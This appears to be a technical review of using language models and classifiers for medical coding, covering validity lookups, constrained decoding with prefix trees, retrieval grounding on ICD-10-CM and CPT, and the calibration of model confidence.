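The human coders and the model should receive the same documents. Kim and Ganapathi gave both the same discharge summary, but the answer key came from hospital staff who had the full chart. The coders and the model should also use the same year's code set and guidelines, because otherwise a change in the rules can look like a mistake, as in MDACE-2025. The human coders need their usual tools and enough time, which the coders in *Read, Attend, and Code* may not have had.

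At least two people should then code each record independently, and the researchers should publish how closely the coders agreed before they discussed the records. MedCode's two coders worked independently at first and then settled their differences. Their initial F1 with each other would be a much better comparison for the top model's 63.57% than 100%, provided the researchers calculate both scores the same way.

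Finally, an expert should settle the differences without knowing which codes came from the model, because a preference for or against AI could otherwise influence the ruling. The expert should also be able to accept more than one answer, since King and colleagues' specialists often split between neighboring levels that were both defensible. Each remaining error can then be recorded as a nonexistent, unsupported or missing code, whether a human coder or the model made it.

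## Can software guarantee that every code exists?

A short program can guarantee that every code exists by comparing each one with the official list and holding back any not on it. A classifier that chooses from the list gives the same guarantee, and so does constrained decoding, which blocks invalid codes as the model writes. None of these methods ensures that the codes are right, and constrained decoding can change both the code the model gives and the confidence attached to it.

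### Checking the finished answer

The simplest method leaves the model alone and works on its answer:

1. Extract each code and put it into the standard format.
2. Open the edition of the list that was in force on the date of care.
3. Look for the code among the complete, billable entries, which exclude headings such as I12.
4. Release the codes on the list and deal with the rest.

The date matters because M72.2 passes for a visit in September 2026 and fails for one in October.

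Invalid codes are harder to correct than to delete. If a model writes the nonexistent code I12.7 instead of I12.9, deleting it still leaves the correct code missing. Asking the model again may not help. In Xu and Bouyarmane's *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), a model had up to three attempts at naming an entry from a made-up list of software tools and never produced a valid name. The program could also substitute the most similar valid code, but I12.7 is one character away from both I12.0 and I12.9, which stand for different stages of disease. A human coder can check the record to determine which is correct.

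### Choosing from a fixed list

A classifier can output only the codes on a list that developers fix when they train it. Once the edition changes, a classifier trained in 2025 can still output M72.2 but can't output M72.21, so it needs the same lookup as any other system.

Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, trained small Llama models on Portuguese death certificates and let them write only valid ICD-10 codes. The models' accuracy in naming the underlying cause of death was at least in line with a conventional classifier's. In principle, the models could also have written codes that were missing from their training data, but the researchers removed such codes from the test.

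Customs officials use another closed code set, the Harmonized System, which has 5,612 six-digit codes for traded goods. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, trained 11 open models on cargo descriptions in two ways. With a plain classifier on top, the models averaged 27.7% accuracy. When the models wrote the code digit by digit, with invalid digits blocked, they averaged 62.7%. Two older systems that predict the code level by level reached 57% and 60%, so using the hierarchy probably accounts for much of the advantage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the answer key, so accuracy here means agreement with another model.

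### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding usually relies on a prefix tree, also called a trie, which stores codes with the same beginning on a shared branch. In a tree of billable codes, "I" leads to "10", which ends a code, and to "12", which doesn't. After "I12." the only branches are "0" and "9". The software then works through the tree as the model writes:

1. It finds the current position in the tree and reads off the tokens that can follow.
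2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. In practice, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains, this means setting the logarithm of the probability to minus infinity.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The model picks a token, and the software moves down the tree. The model can stop only where a complete code ends.

Xu and Bouyarmane's version of the tree takes under a tenth of a second to prepare for 100,000 entries and needs only about 8 megabytes of memory. Commercial services allow fewer entries. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, OpenAI's built-in tool accepts at most 1,000 allowed values and Google's failed at around 120, while ICD-10-CM has 74,719 codes. A hospital that uses such a service would have to split the choice into stages, such as chapter, category and code, or check the answer afterwards.

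The tree must also match how a model splits text into tokens. Kim and colleagues' tree allowed one digit at a time, which suited Qwen and Gemma models. Llama models usually write several digits as one token, and the tree blocked those tokens. Before training on customs codes, using the tree raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 22% to 31% but cut that of Llama-3.1-8B from 11% to under 2%, a problem that fine-tuning removed.

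Xu and Bouyarmane also tried their tree on the full ICD-10-CM list. Every answer was a valid code, but accuracy was 0.0%. Accuracy was also 0.0% when the model wrote freely and software matched its answer to the most similar code. They attribute the result to the limits of the model.

### How blocking changes the answer

Suppose a model reads the record of the patient with hypertension and stage 4 kidney disease. It assigns probabilities of 0.40 to I12.7 (which doesn't exist), 0.35 to I10 and 0.25 to I12.9.

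The model writes the category first. The two codes that begin with I12 have a combined probability of 0.65, against 0.35 for I10. Both categories are valid, so the software blocks neither. After "I12." it blocks the "7", which leaves I12.9 with the whole 0.65. A simpler correction would be to delete I12.7 and divide the probabilities of I10 and I12.9 by their sum, 0.60.

| Code | Model's own probability | After token-by-token blocking | After deleting I12.7 and rescaling |
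|---|---|---|---|
| I12.7 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| I10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| I12.9 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The two corrections disagree about the best code. Blocking also makes I12.9 look far more certain than the model's own preferences justify.

Rescaling is the usual standard for an undistorted result because it preserves the ratio between the model's probabilities for any two valid answers, a condition that *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally. Token-by-token blocking can produce very different probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the example of five-digit strings of 0s and 1s, in which a string that starts with 0 may contain only 0s. A model that assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings should write 00000 one time in 17, but if it is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, blocking makes it write 00000 half the time.

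For this patient, though, blocking gives the right code and rescaling gives the wrong one. A model that starts to write I12.7 has the right category, hypertensive kidney disease, and only the last digit wrong. Blocking shifts the probability of the invalid code to the valid codes in the same category, which is often sensible when the first characters of a code hold its main meaning. The 0.65 is a reasonable measure of the model's confidence in the category I12, but it overstates confidence in the full code.

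Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* that the distortion can grow as the model puts more probability on invalid outputs. To correct it, their program samples a code with invalid tokens blocked and records the share of the model's probability that was on allowed tokens at each step. It accepts the code with a probability equal to the product of these shares, and otherwise samples again.

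In the example, the program draws I10 35% of the time and always accepts it, because it blocked nothing while generating that code. It draws I12.9 65% of the time, but only 0.25/0.65, or 38%, of the probability after "I12." was on the allowed "9", so it accepts I12.9 in 25% of all draws. Accepted codes therefore come out in the ratio 35 to 25, which gives the 0.58 and 0.42 in the last column. The program rejects the remaining 40% of draws, exactly the probability that the model gave to the nonexistent code. A system can record this figure, which ordinary blocking discards.

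### CPTCoder

*CPTCoder* (Wang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests CPT codes to human coders. The system is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on hospital reports, with four additions.

Ordinary tokenizers may split a code such as 99213 into pieces that also appear in unrelated codes. CPTCoder adds a single new token for each of its 365 codes. Each token's representation starts as a blend of the code's official description (85%) and its digits (15%), and training then adjusts it.

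Constrained decoding lets the model write only these tokens, separators and an end marker. Because each code is now one token, the model can't write a valid beginning and then get stuck, so the distortion in the I12 example can't arise within a code.

The system generates several candidate lists of codes and weights each list by the probability of the codes in it. A code's confidence is the total weight of the lists that contain it. If three lists have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two include a given code, that code's confidence is 0.8.

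These weights favor short lists because they leave out the probability of stopping. Suppose the model writes code A and then gives code B a 90% chance. If the candidates are A alone and A with B, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.9, so B's confidence is only 47%. Wang, Shangguan and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank codes but warn against reading them as fully calibrated probabilities.

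The CPT book forbids certain codes from appearing together. If the output contains such a pair, the program repairs the conflict by dropping the code with the lower confidence.

CPTCoder reached a micro F1 of 61% on a deliberately difficult set of 7,735 reports, compared with 49% for the same Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning. On 298 radiology reports from another hospital, the scores were 51% and 46%. CPTCoder's macro F1 on the difficult set was only 20%, so it still performed poorly on rare codes.

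A separate comparison isolates the effect of the new tokens. They cut the share of wrong codes in the output from 36.8% to 24.3%, and the share of "near misses" from 26.2% to 17.1%. The definition of a near miss is loose: just two of a wrong code's five digits need to match a correct code. Both versions used constrained decoding, so the comparison doesn't show what constrained decoding contributed. It guaranteed that every code in the output was on the list, but even with the new tokens about a quarter of the codes were wrong.

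The guarantee also covers a small list, because CPTCoder can output only 365 CPT codes. To build the test data, the researchers checked 49,341 hospital reports against the 2026 CPT book and dropped 10,668 (22%) because they contained outdated codes. Many of those codes were presumably valid when the hospital used them, and a filter with the wrong edition would reject them as nonexistent.

### Hybrid-Code v2

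Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, separates nonexistent codes ("Type I" hallucinations) from unsupported ones ("Type II"). A small medical language model, BioMistral-7B, and a store of known links between terms and codes both propose candidates. Each candidate must then pass five checks:

- The code is in the official ICD-10-CM list.
- The record contains evidence for it.
- The record doesn't deny the condition, as in "no evidence of pulmonary embolism".
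- The condition is current, not part of the patient's history.
- The code doesn't conflict with another under the exclusion rules.

The system releases a code only if it passes every check, and the first check is whether the code is on the list, so no nonexistent code can get through. This proof holds however bad the language model is, provided the software works and uses the right edition of the list. It does not cover Type II errors, because the checks for evidence, denial and timing rely on approximate methods.

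Yu tested the system on 5,000 hospital records. Coverage was 85%, but a record counted as covered if the system found at least one correct code, even if the record required ten. The abstract gives the precision as 92%, but the results table gives it as 88%, with a recall of 82%. The table lists 92% as GPT-4's precision.

The other results also raise doubts. At one setting, GPT-4 has a precision of 90% and a nonexistent-code rate of 18%. Both are shares of the same output, and a nonexistent code can't be correct, so the two can't total more than 100%, yet they total 108%. Two classifiers supposedly produced nonexistent codes 6% and 8% of the time, which is possible only if their lists contained invalid codes. When Yu switched off the check for denied conditions, 8% of the system's codes were nonexistent, although the lookup should have stopped them all. The proof is sound and doesn't depend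 on these measurements, but the accuracy figures are too inconsistent to rely on.

The system's store of links covered only 1,500 codes, about 2% of ICD-10-CM. Yu had automatically expanded it from 1,000 codes. In an audit of 200 new links, 82% were fully correct.

### Does a forced code hide ignorance?

If a claims system rejects an invented code such as I12.7, someone has to look at the record again. Software can force the model to write a valid code instead, but this gives it no new information, so the code may still be wrong and will now pass the check. A hospital may therefore be worse off with a wrong valid code than with an invented one.

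Two experiments outside medicine show the size of this effect. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave small models short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects, and either asked for a certain format or enforced it with constrained decoding. Xu and Bouyarmane had a 1.7-billion-parameter model sort bank customers' questions into 76 categories, with and without blocking. The table shows the results per 100 answers.

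| Experiment | Right and valid | Wrong but valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, format requested | 12 | 50 | 39 |
| Ray, format forced | 11 | 89 | 0 |
| Xu and Bouyarmane, free answer | 5 | 2 | 93 |
| Xu and Bouyarmane, category forced | 25 | 75 | 0 |

In Ray's test, forcing the format produced no additional right answers and turned nearly all the detectable failures into undetected errors. In the banking test, it produced 20 more right answers but also 73 more wrong ones that a lookup would not catch.

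Forcing a model to follow a format can also make its answers less accurate, even when they would have been valid anyway. When Ray had a model fill in calendar entries, every entry was valid with or without the forced format, but the share of correct entries fell from 92% to 48% when the format was forced. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray advises letting a model work out its answer freely and imposing the format only at the end.

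There is also evidence that constraints can improve content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Constraints made every output valid and improved the content for four of the models, while the fifth already had a perfect score. The clearest gains came when a model knew the answer but wrote it in the wrong form, such as "$4.98" where the program needed a number. When a task required two actions and a model had understood only one, the constraint didn't supply the other. By analogy, constrained decoding should repair a code with a misplaced decimal point, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, such as which stage of kidney disease I12.9 covers.

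The tree could include an entry for "no code", so that the model isn't forced to choose a diagnosis. Older models differed in how often they used such an option. In *Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 gave the designated error code for 247 of 19,353 causes of death, while 17% of its answers were wrong. Llama 2 never gave the error code, whereas GPT-3.5 gave it more often than it gave a wrong ICD-10 code.

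The objection is much weaker if a failed lookup sends the case to a human coder. The invented code then serves as a warning, and nobody has to accept a substitute. But the lookup catches only some of the errors. In Soroush and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on ICD-10-CM, it would have rejected fewer than one in five of the wrong codes.

Nobody appears to have used patient records to compare forcing the model to choose an existing code with having a person review the codes that software rejects. The two methods can be combined. For the patient with kidney disease, software could suggest I12.9 and tell the coder that the model's first choice was I12.7, a code that doesn't exist. The coder would get a usable suggestion and a reason to check the stage of the disease before accepting it.

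## Does looking codes up make the answers right?

Looking codes up usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but it helps less as the task gets closer to real coding. When the input is a single diagnosis in official wording, lookup can take a model from almost always wrong to always right. On whole hospital records, checking codes against the code book and guidelines raised one system's F1 from 41% to 51%. Nearly all of that gain came from removing wrong codes, and the system still missed almost half of the required ones. In an experiment on SNOMED CT, a shallow search cut F1 by half or more.

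### From record to code in four steps

Retrieval grounding gives a model entries from the code book, guidelines or past cases to choose from or check against. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) divides the work into extracting, retrieving and selecting, and systems for whole records often add a check against the rules. For the patient with hypertension and stage 4 kidney disease, the steps are:

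1. **Extract.** The model reads the record and lists the conditions that may need a code, such as "hypertension" and "CKD stage 4".
2. **Search.** Software compares each phrase with the descriptions in the code book and returns the closest matches. It often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "CKD stage 4" can then match "chronic kidney disease, stage 4" although the wording differs.
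3. **Select.** The model reads the candidates and picks one, or none if the system allows that.
4. **Check.** The model reads the instructional notes and guidelines for the chosen codes.

The check matters for this patient because a search for "hypertension" will probably return I10, and only the coding rules show that the correct code is I12.9.

A model that must choose from search results can't select a code the search missed. If the search returns 73% of the required codes, the model's recall can't exceed 73%. If the model then picks 80% of the correct codes it is offered, its recall is 58%.

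*KREL* (2026) measured this ceiling on MDACE, the professionally coded hospital records, with the full ICD-10-CM list available. Ranking every code by its similarity to the text found 71% of the required codes, with about 478 candidates per note. Searching down the code hierarchy and following several promising branches at once found 73%, with about 467 candidates per note. Both methods therefore missed more than a quarter of the required codes.

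A longer list of candidate codes is more likely to include the correct ones but makes choosing them harder. *Code Like Humans* tested a model on lists that contained the correct codes for each note plus similar wrong ones, and F1 fell as more wrong codes were added. Adding code descriptions and chapter guidelines to the prompt improved the results, especially with many candidates. The model also chose better when it could reason first than when software made it output a listed code immediately.

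### When the diagnosis is already known

*Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding* (Kwan, Chen and Cheung, 2026) reports the largest improvement. In an experiment run in June 2024, the researchers drew 100 codes at random from the ICD-10-CM list and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the description of each. The model got 6% right from memory. When a search program fetched the 15 closest entries for each description and the same model chose among them, it got all 100 right.

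The original preprint, *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools* (2024), gives the example of glaucoma secondary to eye inflammation in the right eye, at an indeterminate stage. The correct code is H40.41X4. Without looking the code up, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave H40.60X4, the code for drug-induced glaucoma in an unspecified eye, at an indeterminate stage.

This test was unusually easy for a search program because the descriptions came from the official list, so their text was already in the program's index. An exact text search could probably have found the codes without a language model. The experiment shows that lookup can fix the step from description to code, which models do badly from memory, but it didn't test whether a model would find the glaucoma in a long record. Kwan and colleagues say their method still needs testing on real notes.

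Cohen and colleagues found the same advantage in their test with official descriptions. A system that searched an index of descriptions beat the 44% F1 that Claude Opus 4.6 reached from memory on the full list. They explain that the search system only had to match phrases already in the text.

### Emergency visits at Mount Sinai

Several of the researchers who had tested GPT-4's memory for codes later tested lookup with nine language models, using 500 emergency department visits by real patients. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes their 2025 study.

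Each model read the physician's note and wrote a diagnosis in words. Software then found 10 similar diagnosis descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records and showed the model how often each diagnosis occurred. The model used this list to choose a final description and code.

Emergency physicians and two separate AI systems judged the codes without knowing whether a clinician or a model had assigned them. Models did better with the lookup step than without it, and in many cases better than the physicians who had coded the visits. Small open models also performed well. Mount Sinai's summary gives no scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

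Blind judging avoids treating the hospital's original code as the only right answer, which matters because those codes are often disputed. But the study compared the models' codes with those of physicians rather than professional coders. It also covered only the primary diagnosis for patients who went home from the emergency department, which is much easier to code than a hospital stay with a dozen codes.

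Unlike the code book, a hospital's past cases show how its doctors describe a condition, but they also contain the hospital's coding habits and outdated codes. A system that relies on past cases needs a separate check against the current edition of the code book.

### RAG-Coding

Gan and colleagues designed their system, RAG-Coding, for whole hospital stays. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, a common term for giving a language model retrieved text. It has four steps, each carried out by a language model:

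1. **Propose codes.** The model reads a note along with two similar notes that human coders have already coded. It then writes codes from memory and quotes the passage that supports each one.
2. **Check the code book.** Software looks up each proposed code in a graph built from the Tabular List. The graph links I12.9, for instance, to its category I12 and to synonyms such as "hypertensive renal disease". It also records which codes exclude each other and which need an additional code. The model uses these entries to correct the list.
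3. **Summarize the guidelines.** The model finds the relevant sections through the guidelines' table of contents and condenses them into a few rules for each code.
4. **Check the guidelines.** The model compares the note with those rules and decides whether to keep, remove or replace each code.

Unlike most retrieval systems, RAG-Coding doesn't search for candidates in the first step. Gan and colleagues tried using the quoted passages to search for more codes, but in early trials the search mostly returned codes the model had already proposed, along with many irrelevant ones.

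The table compares the micro F1 of RAG-Coding and two other systems on the same 61 hospital stays. MDACE-2025 is the version that another coder recoded under the 2025 guidelines. Both language-model systems used GPT-5.

| System | Codes it can assign | MDACE | MDACE-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Coding | about 70,000 | 54% | 56% |
| *Code Like Humans* | about 70,000 | 46% | 45% |
| PLM-ICD (classifier) | about 16,000 | 53% | 48% |

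*Code Like Humans*, the best of the earlier language-model systems in the comparison, also consults the code book and guidelines. Gan and colleagues attribute their eight-point lead on MDACE to presenting this material as links between codes and short rules instead of pages of guideline text.

RAG-Coding's one-point lead over PLM-ICD on MDACE is too small to mean much, since scores varied by up to about three points between runs. When the researchers limited RAG-Coding to PLM-ICD's 16,000 codes, it found 64% of the required codes, compared with PLM-ICD's 53%, but its precision was lower (48% versus 54%). Under the same limit, RAG-Coding scored below PLM-ICD with each of the four other language models they tried, in some cases slightly and in others clearly.

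RAG-Coding's eight-point lead over PLM-ICD on MDACE-2025 is more informative. RAG-Coding used the same 2025 code book and guidelines as the human coder, while PLM-ICD had learned from records coded under older rules. A hospital can update a lookup system by replacing its reference files, but it needs newly coded records to teach a classifier a new code.

### Fewer wrong codes, but no more right ones

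Gan and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on MDACE and scored its output after different steps. In a separate test, they had GPT-4.1 review its proposed codes without any reference material. The last column below is calculated from precision and recall.

| Codes scored | Precision | Recall | F1 | Extra codes per 100 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed from memory | 34% | 54% | 41% | 105 |
| After a self-check from memory | 35% | 53% | 41% | 98 |
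| After the code book check | 42% | 53% | 47% | 73 |
| After the guideline check | 48% | 54% | 51% | 59 |

The two lookup steps removed over two fifths of the extra codes, but recall stayed the same. About 46 of every 100 required codes were missing both before and after.

Asking the model to check its own work had almost no effect, and a second self-check didn't help. This is probably because a model that gets a code's meaning wrong the first time will get it wrong again during the review. The test used a single model and a simple prompt, so a stronger model might catch more of its own errors.

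The researchers then checked 20 notes by hand to see which changes were right. The code book check removed 43 codes, 39 of them (91%) correctly. For example, it removed A41.53, sepsis due to *Serratia* bacteria, because the note named *Klebsiella*. But removing codes at random would have been right about 73% of the time, because only 27% of the codes on these notes were correct before the check.

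The four codes that the check wrongly removed were for nicotine dependence, type 2 diabetes, depression and osteoarthritis. The notes mentioned each of these only once or twice, usually in the patient's medical history. Models often overlook such background conditions, and the check deleted some that the model had found.

The guideline check made 31 changes:

| Change | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
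| Removed a code | 19 | 17 |
| Replaced a code | 2 | 2 |
| Added a code | 10 | 2 |

In one replacement, the model changed I10 to I12.9 because the patient had both hypertension and chronic kidney disease. The first section's example uses the same rule.

The two correct additions were codes for sepsis and septic shock, which the guidelines require together. Six of the eight wrong additions were more specific than the record justified. The guidelines tell coders to be specific when the documentation supports it, and the model seems to have applied that rule without its condition. In another case, it added a code for a missing kidney to the record of a patient with a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. Ten additions are too few for a precise error rate, but they give little reason to let this system add codes without human review.

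The whole process cost about 25 cents per stay with GPT-4.1. About two thirds of that was for summarizing guidelines, and a hospital could reuse the summaries, which would cut the cost to about 8 cents.

### Conditions that the search never reaches

*Code Like Humans* shows where a system that begins with a search loses codes. The system copies the procedure that Britain's National Health Service teaches its coders. One model extracts passages that may need a code. Software finds the ten closest terms in the Alphabetic Index for each passage, and a second model picks the terms that fit. A third model compares the resulting codes with the chapter guidelines, and a fourth resolves conflicts.

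The index helps because the same word can lead to very different codes. "Sepsis" appears 39 times in the code hierarchy. The index lists A22.7 under anthrax and T81.44 under sepsis after a procedure, so the context narrows the choice.

The largest version had a recall of 62% after the first stage, 53% after the second and 47% at the end, while precision rose from 6% to 40%. For every 100 correct codes, the system missed 53, and 38 of those were lost before any model began choosing among the candidates. These results come from a test limited to about 1,000 codes. When the researchers let a smaller version choose from the full list, its F1 fell from 38% to 32%.

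The system missed codes for different reasons in different chapters. For mental disorders and the Z codes, the model often failed to extract relevant passages such as "quit smoking", "depression" or "Hx of CVA" (a history of stroke). For cancers, injuries and their external causes, the search often failed even when given passages that human experts had marked.

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) let models choose what to look up. The models could search the index and its special tables, browse the hierarchy, read full code entries and consult the guidelines. Software rejected any code that had not been returned by a search. The researchers ran the same models on the same 150 discharge summaries with and without these tools. The table gives micro F1 for rare codes, which occurred at most 100 times in a large set of hospital records, and for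 common codes, which occurred more than 1,000 times.

| Model | Rare, from memory | Rare, with tools | Common, from memory | Common, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 35% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 15% | 28% | 57% | 55% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 13% | 30% | 51% | 55% |

Lookup helped most with rare codes, which models are least likely to have memorized. It also helped models find some codes they had missed, raising Claude Opus 4.6's recall on rare codes from 32% to 40%. Precision again rose more, from 13% to 32%.

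A second test used 153 summaries of patients with injuries or complications. A patient who falls may need one code for the injury, another for the fall and a third for the place where it happened. With Claude Opus 4.6, the fixed procedure from *Code Like Humans* had an F1 of 1% to 3% on these codes. When the same model could choose its own searches, it reached 28% to 36%. On rare codes in the general test, however, the fixed procedure did better, with 56% against 35%.

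Even the more flexible system missed most of the injury-related codes. Depending on the type of code, 66% to 86% of those it missed had never appeared in its search results. For example, the guidelines call for codes for where an injury happened, but a discharge summary often gives the model no particular reason to search for one.

Unsupported codes had a different cause. The models had read the full entries for between 74% and 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them. In one case, the discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Claude Opus 4.6 found the guideline for uncertain inpatient diagnoses and correctly coded both conditions. It also coded sleep apnea from the patient's history, which the hospital's coders had left out. Yock and colleagues call that choice defensible. The code was real and its description matched the history, so the only question was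 whether sleep apnea had affected this stay.

### Checking neighboring codes

If a model finds the right condition but gets the last characters of the code wrong, the correct code should be nearby in the code book. In *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's recall on 958 hospital admissions with and without a search. For the search, GPT-4.1 named the diagnoses and software found the ten closest codes for each. This raised recall at the more detailed level from 18.0% to 20.6%. Recall of broad categories didn't change, so the search didn't uncover conditions that the model had overlooked.

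Both methods produced about 140 candidates per admission, although the hospital had assigned only about nine codes. Around one candidate in a hundred was correct, so the output was at best a shortlist for another step. Several of the researchers work for Rhazes AI, which sells the system.

Yuan and colleagues built a checking step for near misses. After a model writes its codes, software gathers each code's neighbors, including those under the same heading, those under related headings and those that the index links to it. The model reads the neighbors' descriptions and picks the code that best fits the note. In one case, it changed M25.561, pain in the right knee, to M25.562 because the note described the left knee.

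The researchers first tested this step with the correct code always among the options. Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the correct code 82% to 90% of the time when it saw only descriptions, depending on which neighbors were included. They then tested the whole process on outpatient notes that two experts had coded. "Perfect choice" is the F1 the system would reach if it picked the correct code whenever that code was among the neighbors.

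| Source of the first codes | Before checking | After checking | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 24.8% | 29.4% | 31.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 41.6% | 47.2% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3, fine-tuned | 56.9% | 57.6% | 67.3% |

Checking helped the weaker coders and made almost no difference to the stronger ones, because the check can also replace correct codes, and stronger coders have more of them. Suppose a model gets 55 codes out of 100 right, and the correct code is among the neighbors for another 11. A check that chooses correctly 82% of the time will fix about nine of the 11 but spoil about ten of the 55, leaving the model with 54 right.

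In the last column, even a perfect choice among neighbors leaves F1 at 67% or below, because many correct codes aren't close to anything the model wrote. These models are now old, and newer ones may choose more accurately, but a better choice still can't recover a condition that the model never mentioned.

### When lookup lowers the score

Retrieval almost eliminated nonexistent SNOMED CT identifiers in Born and colleagues' experiment, but it made the models' answers much worse by the usual measure. The table compares retrieval with a setting where the models found phrases the same way but recalled the identifiers from memory. The overlap score measures how well the text linked to each concept matches the reference, averaged over distinct concepts.

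| Model | F1, from memory | F1, with retrieval | Overlap, from memory | Overlap, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 19% | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 23% | 9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 22% | 5% | 14% |

The search returned only five candidates for each phrase, chosen by how closely their formal names matched it. The right concept can be left out because an abbreviation such as "MCV" has little in common with a formal name, or because similar concepts fill all five places. A model that remembered the right identifier couldn't use it unless it was among the five. Born and colleagues kept the list short to avoid overloading the model, and write that they were not trying to optimize the search.

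Overlap scores, however, improved with retrieval for all three models. This measure counts each distinct concept equally, so retrieval may have raised the scores by helping with many rare concepts, even while hurting common ones whose identifiers the models already knew. That would fit Yock and colleagues' finding that lookup helps most with rare codes, but the published scores don't show whether it happened.

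Some of the retrieved identifiers may also have been close to the reference answer but scored as wrong. Amazon's medical coding tool had an F1 of 0.25% when only its first suggestion counted, and 22% when any of its top five suggestions counted. Born and colleagues explain that the first suggestion was often reasonable but broader or narrower than the reference, such as "adverse reaction" instead of "adverse reaction to drug". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a poor search can do harm, but weak evidence about retrieval in general.

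*Symphony for Medical Coding*, from the vendor Corti, whose researchers led the work on *Code Like Humans*, also reports mixed results on diagnosis codes. Corti tested general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with and without tools, using the full code list. Tools improved performance in some cases, but not consistently across datasets and models. In Yock and colleagues' tests, Qwen's F1 on common codes was two points lower with tools, a difference within the margin of error.

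A tool can also change how a model searches. When Yock and colleagues let models query the classifier PLM-ICD for suggestions, GPT-5.2 did better on rare codes because it had explored too little on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse, running 31% fewer index searches and spending more of its effort checking the classifier's suggestions, which are weakest for rare codes.

Corti's system, Symphony, extends *Code Like Humans* with better search and reasoning. On MDACE, Symphony chose from a subset of codes and had an F1 of 58%, compared with 51% for the best earlier system that Corti lists. Part of that lead may come from Corti giving Symphony all of a patient's notes at once, whereas earlier studies coded them one at a time. On neurology notes from Britain's National Health Service, choosing from the full British code list, Symphony scored 33% and GPT-5.4 scored 18%. Corti attributes part of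 the remaining error to the hospital's coders, who often chose a broad code where the notes supported a more specific one.

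## Can a model's confidence in a code be trusted?

A raw confidence score is seldom a reliable estimate of the chance that a code is right. Classifiers' scores are informative, and a hospital can correct those scores using records it has already coded. Language models' stated confidence is often high even when most of their answers are wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy in assigning ICD-10-CM or CPT codes to patient records, so most of the evidence on language models comes from medical exam questions and questions about medical images.

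### Where the scores come from

A classifier such as PLM-ICD gives every code on its list a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score toward 1 for codes the hospital assigned and toward 0 for the rest, so the score estimates whether that hospital's coders would assign the code. The way a classifier handles long records can distort this estimate. Gomes, Coutinho and Martins (2024), in *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings*, split discharge summaries into chunks and gave each code its highest score from any chunk. They suspect that this inflates confidence, since a long record has more chances to produce a high score by accident.

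A language model has token probabilities, which software can multiply together. If the model gives "I12" a probability of 90% and then gives ".9" a probability of 80%, the probability of I12.9 is 72%. This is the chance that the model writes that exact string, and it can mislead in several ways:

- Longer codes tend to score lower because they have more tokens to multiply. A common correction, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes, is to take the T-th root of the product for a code of T tokens. But that can hide a crucial doubt. Suppose a model is 99% sure of four tokens in S72.141D and 50% sure of "141", which distinguishes the right femur from the left. The product is 48%, but the corrected score is 86%.
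- Probability can be spread over several acceptable codes. If a model gives 48% each to the office visit codes 99213 and 99214, each looks like a coin flip, even if an auditor would accept either.
- Blocking invalid tokens changes the probabilities, as the I12 example showed, and CPTCoder's scores, which also come from token probabilities, are meant only for ranking.

Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the token probabilities or anything else inside the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that the stated percentage depended on a separate, almost unrelated pattern of activity.

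Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often each code comes up. A code that appears in nine of ten answers would get a confidence of 90%. This measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it learned M72.2 from old text, it may write M72.2 ten times out of ten, although the code is no longer billable. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), language models labeled teachers' messages using a list of 72 codes. When four of the models labeled the messages again, 71% to 99% of their answers were identical to the first ones. But the models and the human coders chose identical sets of codes for fewer than 18% of messages. The researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible, so much of the consistency came from those settings.

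Finally, developers can train a separate model on past answers to predict which new ones will be right. The predictor may learn which kinds of cases are easy without examining the case itself. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, trained predictors for models that answer questions about medical images. A classifier given only the question's text achieved much of the same improvement in ranking. A predictor for medical codes could similarly learn that I10 is usually right and rare codes are usually wrong, without checking the patient's record.

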